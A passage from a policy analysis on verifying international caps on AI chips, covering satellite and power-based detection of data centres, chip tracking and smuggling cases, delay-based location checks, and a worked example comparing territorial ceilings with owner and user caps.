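Inspectors have to find the chips before they can check any of the three limits. Checking Norway's territorial ceiling requires access to Norway, while checking an owner cap on a company with sites in 20 countries requires information from all 20.

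### What is visible from outside

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so a large one needs cooling equipment that satellites can see. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a July 2026 survey of verification methods, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts. They equate this with about 10,000 H100s, though at the 1.4 kilowatts per chip used earlier, 10 megawatts would power only about 7,000.

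A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but it has rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a whole row of them looks odd. Smaller sites are much harder to tell from their neighbours:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide above this power |
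|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes from one image classifier, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may do better. The limit also becomes less useful each year, because newer chips do more work per watt, so a 10-megawatt site can hold more H100-equivalents.

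Electricity records help narrow the search because data centres draw power steadily day and night. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The American authorities have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of over 10,000 megawatts. An AI cluster that draws 0.1 megawatts uses about as much power as a mid-size business with a lot of refrigeration.

AI chips are even harder to find in a building full of other computers. A bank with a 20-megawatt data centre could use 7 megawatts of it to run 5,000 H100s without changing the outside of the building. Everyone knows the data centre is there, but only someone who goes inside or sees the purchase records can tell what it contains.

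A government can also hide a site deliberately by building it underground or by generating its electricity on site, so that the grid operator has no record of it. Seismic sensors can pick up the vibration of cooling fans through the ground, but only if inspectors already suspect the place and can put sensors near it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspectors would struggle to find underwater sites or other highly secret ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

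### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because many small sites can work together as one large one and the supply chain is narrow. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three companies make the special memory that AI chips need. If inspectors record each chip as it leaves the factory, it doesn't matter whether the buyer puts it in a cluster of 100,000 chips or 50. Scher and colleagues add that even a classified government programme has probably bought its chips through traceable channels.

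Tracking from the factory works best for chips not yet made. For the existing stock, Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures, which cover about 20.2 million chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the company that owns them, but has identified the sites of only 15%. The comparison somewhat understates how many chips can be located, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. Even so, owners are easier to establish than sites for anyone working remotely from sales figures and company reports.

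Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to identify the owners of many of the other 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is too high to be very reassuring, since a million H100-equivalents could finish a forbidden run of 10²⁷ operations in 29 days.

Paper records also become less reliable with every sale. A chip may go from Nvidia to a server builder, then to a distributor, a reseller and finally a customer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates checks of export documents as having low effectiveness, because smugglers can forge the documents and hide behind obscure companies.

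#### Smuggling and the Megaspeed inquiry

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled AI chips. In a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) said that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth" of chips. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, $1 billion would buy about 32,000 H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. If each held eight chips, that would be about 7,300 chips, enough to fill a site close to the smallest size that satellites reliably detect.

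The investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, shows how slowly an inquiry can move. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026.

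On 23 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List (Liang, 2026, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*). American companies now need a licence to deal with them, which the government will probably refuse. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" of diversion, and notes that the rule does not say any diversion occurred.

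Some chips seem to have reached China. Two Chinese firms installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, according to a Bloomberg report in Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that builds Nvidia chips into servers, checked the serial numbers of servers that had reportedly turned up in Shanghai and found that it had sold those machines to a company in Malaysia near the end of 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026).

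So serial numbers work, but in this case only about a year after delivery, and only once somebody had found the servers. Until then, an inspector relying on the delivery records would have counted them towards Malaysia. A year is too long for a treaty meant to give other governments a few months' warning.

### Inspecting the building

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective, though costly and intrusive. The company first hands over a list of its chips with their serial numbers and a map of the racks. Inspectors then check a random sample, which can be fairly small. If 1% of the listed chips are missing, a random check of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one missing chip, whether the site has 30,000 chips or 300,000.

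Sampling from a list can show that chips have left, but for a territorial ceiling the worry is usually chips that are not on any list. Inspectors would therefore also have to walk through the whole building and look for hidden rooms. The two checks support each other if every country takes part, because a chip missing from Malaysia's list must be somewhere else.

Inspectors also have to make sure the chips are real. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used dummy servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise checking credentials against names submitted beforehand and testing that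 the equipment runs.

Inspection by video is cheaper, but the company can stage it, perhaps with AI-generated pictures. A more unusual idea is to pick a few serial numbers at random and require the owner to send back those chips at short notice. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as highly effective, because an owner whose chip is in China would have to get it out of the country in time to return it. Nobody has yet used this method to enforce export controls.

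### Chips that prove where they are

A chip can also help to prove its own location. A trusted server at a known address sends it a message and measures how long the reply takes. A signal in optical fibre covers 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back. The greatest possible distance is therefore

d = 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100 × t

where t is the delay in milliseconds and d is in kilometres. *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (2026) uses the same limit to test where computers on the internet claim to be.

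Suppose a server in Singapore contacts a chip that is supposed to be in Johor. If the reply arrives after 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 38 milliseconds. The chip's owner can delay the reply, making the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may mean that the chip has moved or that the network is busy.

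The method is better suited to export controls than to territorial ceilings. American officials mainly want to know that a chip is not in China, and an error of 300 kilometres in Johor hardly matters for that. Enforcing a territorial ceiling requires telling Johor from Singapore, which are so close that the difference in delay is a fraction of a millisecond. Cables also take detours, and equipment along the way adds delay, so chips in the two places could easily give the same result. Inspectors could get a more precise answer from a trusted server inside each declared site, if they could protect it from tampering.

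Tests so far are small. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes checking a rented machine against its true site and 11 false ones around the world. The method accepted the true site and rejected nine of the false ones, but could not rule out the other two. One of the 169 computers used for the measurements was registered at the wrong location, so an inspectorate would have to verify the locations of its own servers before relying on them.

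#### Is the right chip answering?

A smuggler could move a chip to Shanghai and leave a decoy in Johor to reply in its place. To prevent this, the chip signs its replies with a secret key stored inside it. But someone with the chip in a laboratory might extract the key and copy it to the decoy.

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences. In their test, parts of the chip race to read and increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs from chip to chip. On 24 of Nvidia's H200s, one run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. If the single-run error rate held for 100,000 chips, inspectors would have about 1,200 false alarms to resolve in each round, so they would want the second run.

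Timing is a bigger problem because each run takes about 2.9 seconds, far longer than the delays inspectors want to measure. A smuggler who made the calculation 1.3% faster would save 38 milliseconds, enough to hide a move from Singapore to Shanghai. Tee and Happel recognise this risk and say the method needs more development and testing by people trying to break it.

Some governments may object to revealing exactly where their chips are. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes secure hardware that could prove a chip is in a permitted area without revealing its position. That would suit an export control. It would also suit a territorial ceiling if the permitted area were one country and inspectors could still count the chips there. Timing methods cannot locate a chip that is switched off in a warehouse.

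### The Chip Security Act

American law does not yet require these location checks. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would change that for exports. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the act becomes law to require a security mechanism for exported advanced chips (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department may choose the mechanism, which could be a location signal or a periodic audit.

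Rehman objects to the word "periodic", because an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. The objection is fair, and the department could meet it by making the audits random. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists a weaker option, which is for companies to attest where their chips are.

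The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says that Nvidia representatives told him privately they could do the tracking. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Its later decision to require tracking software from some foreign cloud customers suggests that at least some tracking is practical. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed the bill.

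Even if it passes, the act will not produce the figures needed for territorial ceilings. It covers only chips that go abroad, whereas nearly three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States. It is also meant to show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, which an audit could establish without counting the chips in each country.

### Chips in boxes

Suppose inspectors find every chip in a country. They still need rules about which ones to count. The CFE negotiators had to settle this for tanks that were not in service, and the adapted text published by the OSCE keeps a list of exemptions. Most of the same questions return for chips:

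| Equipment | Rule for tanks | Difficulty for chips |
|---|---|---|
| In manufacture or factory testing | Did not count | Taiwan always has a very large stock |
| Awaiting export | Did not count, but had to be separate from counted equipment | An owner could store chips for years |
| Passing through a country | Exempt from its territorial ceiling for up to 21 days, and 42 days in all countries together | Few, if the chips stay in their boxes |
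| Used only for research and development | Did not count | AI laboratories would be exempt |
| Out of service, awaiting disposal | Did not count | Old chips still work |

A limit on the chips in a country has to exempt those still being manufactured. If factories made 10 million H100-equivalents a year and every chip spent six weeks in Taiwan for testing, assembly and packing, more than a million H100-equivalents would be there at any time. A limit that included them would either stop the industry or be too high to restrain anyone.

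The exemption for exports needs more care. Tanks awaiting export could stand at no more than ten of a state's declared military sites, which the state had to name in the previous year's report, but the rule set no time limit. Under the same rule for chips, a government could store 300,000 chips in a warehouse as "awaiting export" and install them when it chose. A limit of, say, 60 days would help, as would sealing the boxes and requiring that the warehouse not have enough power to run the chips.

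The transit rules would need little change for chips. Under the adapted treaty, states had to report tanks in transit, and the delivery could not normally put the destination country over its ceiling. An air shipment of chips would rarely need close to the 21 days allowed in one country.

Copying the research exemption would be a serious mistake, because a data centre used only for research may be training the system that the agreement forbids. Tanks kept only for research are probably prototypes, and a few of those don't threaten anyone. Negotiators could exempt a few sample chips for testing hardware, but they should count every other chip that can run.

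The count should also include spare chips and installed chips that are switched off, because the owner can put them to work within hours or days. The question of whether to count idle units hardly came up for tanks.

### How much easier is a territorial ceiling?

Avellar and Grunewald's ratings clearly favour territorial ceilings at known sites. Avellar and Grunewald rate inspections, return requests and timing as highly effective ways of checking location. They give a medium rating at best to checks on customers' identities and to audits of how much computing capacity cloud providers supply to each customer, and a low rating to comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business. The ratings are judgements about export controls rather than measured error rates, and the high rating for timing looks generous for neighbouring countries.

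A territorial ceiling probably takes much less work to check than a cap on owners or users. Suppose a country has ten big sites, each with two owners and 500 customers. For a territorial ceiling, inspectors keep ten inventories and watch what enters and leaves. For an owner cap, they need the same inventories, 20 sets of ownership papers, and matching figures from every other country where those owners have chips. For a user cap, they need the records of 5,000 customers, some of whom are renting for somebody else, and those records may be out of date within hours.

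Territorial ceilings are therefore moderately easier to verify than owner caps and much easier than user caps, as long as the host country lets inspectors in. If it doesn't, owner caps are easier to verify, because sales records are available outside the country. A hidden chip goes uncounted under all three limits.

Inspectors who only count chips also learn fewer secrets. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach, because information that reassures one side may also help it spy on the other. A count reveals a site's capacity, which a rival can often estimate from the site's power supply. Customer records could reveal which sites work for the army and how a developer organises its training.

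The required accuracy of the count is a political decision. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

The acceptable error in a chip count depends on how large a training run must be before it is forbidden. If a country with a ceiling of 400,000 H100-equivalents hides another 10,000, the time it needs for a forbidden run of 10²⁷ operations falls from 73 days to 71, which other governments could tolerate. If it hides 100,000, the time falls to 59 days, which is more serious but still leaves them most of their warning time. Under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations, 10,000 hidden chips could finish a forbidden run on their own in three days.

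## The limits compared on one worked example

In this invented example, countries A, B and C have signed an agreement that combines territorial ceilings with caps on companies. Country D has not signed. All figures are in thousands of H100-equivalents unless written out in full. A and B may each host 100, and C may host 50. No company may own more than 110 across all countries, or use more than 110, whether owned or rented. Companies X and Y own all the chips, and at the start each uses only its own.

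| | In A | In B | In C | Company total | Company cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company X | 80 | 0 | 30 | 110 | 110 |
| Company Y | 0 | 70 | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| Country total | 80 | 70 | 50 | 200 | |
| Territorial ceiling | 100 | 100 | 50 | | |
| Room left | 20 | 30 | 0 | | |

Every total is within its limit, though X and C have no room left. The company cap is higher than any country's ceiling, so a company has to build in at least two countries to reach it. In the adapted CFE Treaty text published by the OSCE, by contrast, a European state's national ceiling could not exceed its territorial ceiling, so it always had room on its own territory for all the tanks it was allowed to own.

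Each change below starts again from this table, except the second, which keeps the rental from the first.

### Y rents chips from X

Y rents 25 of the 30 that X owns in C. No chip moves or changes owner, so C still hosts 50, X still owns 110 and Y still owns 90. But X now uses 85 and Y uses 115, which is 5 over Y's cap. A rental of this size is realistic, since Tencent's deal with a Japanese cloud provider was for about 34.

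Officials in C cannot detect the breach by themselves. They can find out that Y uses 45 in their country, but someone has to add the 70 that Y uses in B.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of November 2026 would require a licence for this rental if Y had its headquarters in China and the chips were American, because the rental is about 33 times the threshold. The rule would not require a licence if Y were Canadian.

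### Y trains one model on all 115

Y now links its 70 chips in B with its 45 in C and trains a single model on all 115. None of the three countries could host a run that large alone, but B still has 70 chips and C still has 50, so both remain within their ceilings.

By the formula for T, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would take 418 days on the 70 in B alone. It would take 254 days on 115 at one site, or about 291 with the estimated loss from linking two sites. A company that filled A's whole ceiling by itself would need 293 days. Y therefore saves about 127 days compared with using B alone, but only about 2 days compared with the largest run that one country could host. The gain would be much bigger with more countries.

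The user cap only partly deals with this. Y exceeds the cap because of the rental, but if it gave back 5, it could link the remaining 110 without breaking any limit. X and Y could also train a model together on all 200, each using only its own chips. That would take about 181 days, including the estimated loss from linking three sites, and every company and country would stay within its limits.

A limit of 100 on the chips that work on any one model would rule out all these runs. Inspectors could look for such runs by adding up linked sites, as the American rule does, but proving what a set of chips has trained is much harder than finding a cable between sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the technology, finds that international proposals depend on tools that are not yet good enough, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training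 run followed the rules.

### X moves chips to a country outside the agreement

X moves its 30 chips from C to D. C's total falls to 20, and the total in the three member countries falls from 200 to 170. X still owns 110, and the world total is still 200. Nobody has broken a limit, and C's lower total makes it look safer, but inspectors can no longer visit 30 of the chips.

With territorial ceilings alone, X could buy another 30 for C and own 140. The owner cap prevents that, provided X reports its chips in D honestly. Other companies can still use the room under C's ceiling. Y could add 20 there and a new company 10, which would bring the world total to 230.

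The danger depends on how large a run the agreement forbids. The chips in D alone would need about 975 days for a run of 10²⁷ operations. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁴ operations, which the same chips could exceed in about a day.

The Soviet Union used the same gap when it moved weapons east of the Urals during the CFE negotiations. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks* puts the number at about 57,000 and says the move violated no commitment. Moscow later promised to destroy or convert 14,500 of the weapons by the end of 1995, but did not finish with the tanks among them until 2003.

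To prevent such moves, an agreement needs to limit where chips may go as well as how many there are. The adapted CFE Treaty let members transfer weapons within the treaty area only to other members. For chips, Scher and Thiergart describe a shared list of restricted countries and an international authority that issues the licences. X would then need a licence before sending chips to D. They admit that such an arrangement seems difficult to protect against a member that later decides to break it.

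### C's government seizes everything

C's government sends soldiers into the data centres and takes 30 from X and 20 from Y. C's ceiling limits the government's gain to 50. With owner caps alone, X and Y could have put all their chips in C, and the government could have taken all 200. A training run of 10²⁷ operations would take the government 585 days with 50 and 146 days with 200.

If C's government owned no chips before, it could seize 50 and stay under the owner cap of 110. An agreement that relied on owner caps would therefore need a separate ban on seizures.

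A host can also take part of the capacity without taking ownership. On 2 November, Meduza's *Putin orders private data centers in Russia to reserve 10%* (2026) reported a decree that requires private owners to set aside a tenth of their available space and capacity for state needs. A government commission decides when the state may use it. A similar decree in C would give the government the use of 5, far below the user cap. No owner's total would change. If C hosted all 200, the government would get the use of 20.

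### X hides chips behind a shell company

X secretly sets up company Z, which buys 40 and installs them in A. On paper, X still owns 110 and Z owns 40, so both are within the owner cap, but X controls 150. A now hosts 120, and its inspectors can object that this is 20 over its limit without knowing who controls Z.

The ceiling undoes only part of the deception. If Z removes 20, A is back within its limit, but X still controls 130. X could instead have had Z put 20 in A and 30 in B, which would have filled both ceilings exactly and left X with 160. Territorial ceilings limit this kind of cheating to the room left under them, which Lachowski calls "headroom" and which is 50 here. Headroom can be large. By Lachowski's figures, the CFE states in 2002 held nearly 30,000 fewer weapons than the adapted treaty would have allowed.

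The alternative is to find out who controls Z, and the case of Megaspeed shows how long that can take. CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* (2026) describes suspicions that the company is a front for the Chinese government. *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) follows corporate records through a network of companies to past Chinese state investment. Past investment does not prove present control, and Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. According to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), the company says that American and Malaysian officials and Nvidia inspected it over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers. Even if that is correct, finding the chips in the right building does not settle who controls the company, which inspectors enforcing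 a territorial ceiling would not need to know.

### The five changes side by side

| Change | Territorial ceilings | Owner cap | User cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Y rents 25 from X in C | No total changes | No total changes | **Exceeded:** Y uses 115 |
| 2. Y trains one model on all 115 | No country exceeds its ceiling | No owner exceeds the cap | **Exceeded by 5**, but a run on 110 would be allowed |
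| 3. X moves 30 from C to D | C falls to 20, and others can fill the gap | **X stays at 110** and cannot replace the 30 | Same as the owner cap, if X uses the chips itself |
| 4. C's government seizes everything | **Gain limited to 50** | Gain could be 200 | Gain could be 200 |
| 5. X adds 40 in A through a shell company | **Exceeded:** A hosts 120 | X appears to own 110 | X appears to use 110 |

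Territorial ceilings and a user cap together at least partly address most of these changes. The owner cap closes a gap that the rental opens, though it otherwise seems to add little. While Y rents 25 chips from X, X uses only 85. With a user cap but no owner cap, X could buy another 25 and install them in A and B. When the rental ended, X would have 135 chips ready to switch on.

Combining the limits also restrains growth through new companies, because the ceilings hold the total in the member countries to 250 however many companies there are. But the combination is less flexible, since X cannot expand anywhere, even though A and B have room, and Y can add only 20. Only new companies can use the rest of the room.

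Scher and Thiergart suggest a registry in which owners record their chips and the chips' locations, and update the entry after each sale. Inspectors could use it to check both the ceilings and the owner cap. In the fifth case, it would list Z as the owner of 40 in A. That would give officials a company to investigate, though it would not expose X. Officials would need separate records for rentals.

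#### If the host has to consent

Host consent could stop the rental in the first case if it covered users as well as buildings. Y's share of the computing capacity in C would rise from 40% to 90%, and C's government might not want to depend so heavily on one customer. It could refuse for that reason without knowing anything about Y's chips in B. But it might also welcome the business and approve a rental that breaks the user cap, so host consent could not replace the cap.

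To make this choice, C would need to know who uses its data centres. Malaysia is considering a law that would let its government monitor how data centres operate, including their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

In the fourth case, a consent requirement gives no protection, because the government that gives consent is the one that seizes the chips. The requirement might even give C an excuse, since C could withdraw its consent, declare the data centres illegal and keep their contents. An agreement should therefore require an owner who loses consent to remove its chips, and require the host to let it do so.

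### Honest counts, equal chips and known users

The example assumes that everyone counts honestly, but some results would hold despite large errors. In the fifth case, A hosts 120 chips, so inspectors could miss almost a sixth of them and still find more than 100. In the first case, Y is over its cap by only 5 out of 115. If the operators' records understated its use by a little over 4%, nobody would notice the breach. The fourth case depends on C being honest. If C had hidden another 10 chips before the seizure, its government would end up with 60.

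The figures also don't show that some H100-equivalents are more useful than others. If X's 30 in C were all Nvidia H20s, there would be about 197,000 of them, with as much memory as 237,000 H100s. If C's government seized them, it would gain far more capacity for running finished models than the figure of 30 suggests. Manufacturers could also make chips that run models well but train them poorly, and seizing those would help less with a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart think such chips may need further work before other governments could rely on them being poor at training.

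An agreement must also specify which types of chip count. Koopmanschap and Barten look only at specialised AI chips and leave open whether ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards could be used to break an agreement. If they could, X might buy many consumer graphics cards without changing any figure in the example.

Finally, the example assumes that inspectors know who uses each chip. If Y rented its 25 through a reseller, X's records would show the reseller as the customer. Y would appear to use 90, and inspectors would find no breach of any limit in the first case.
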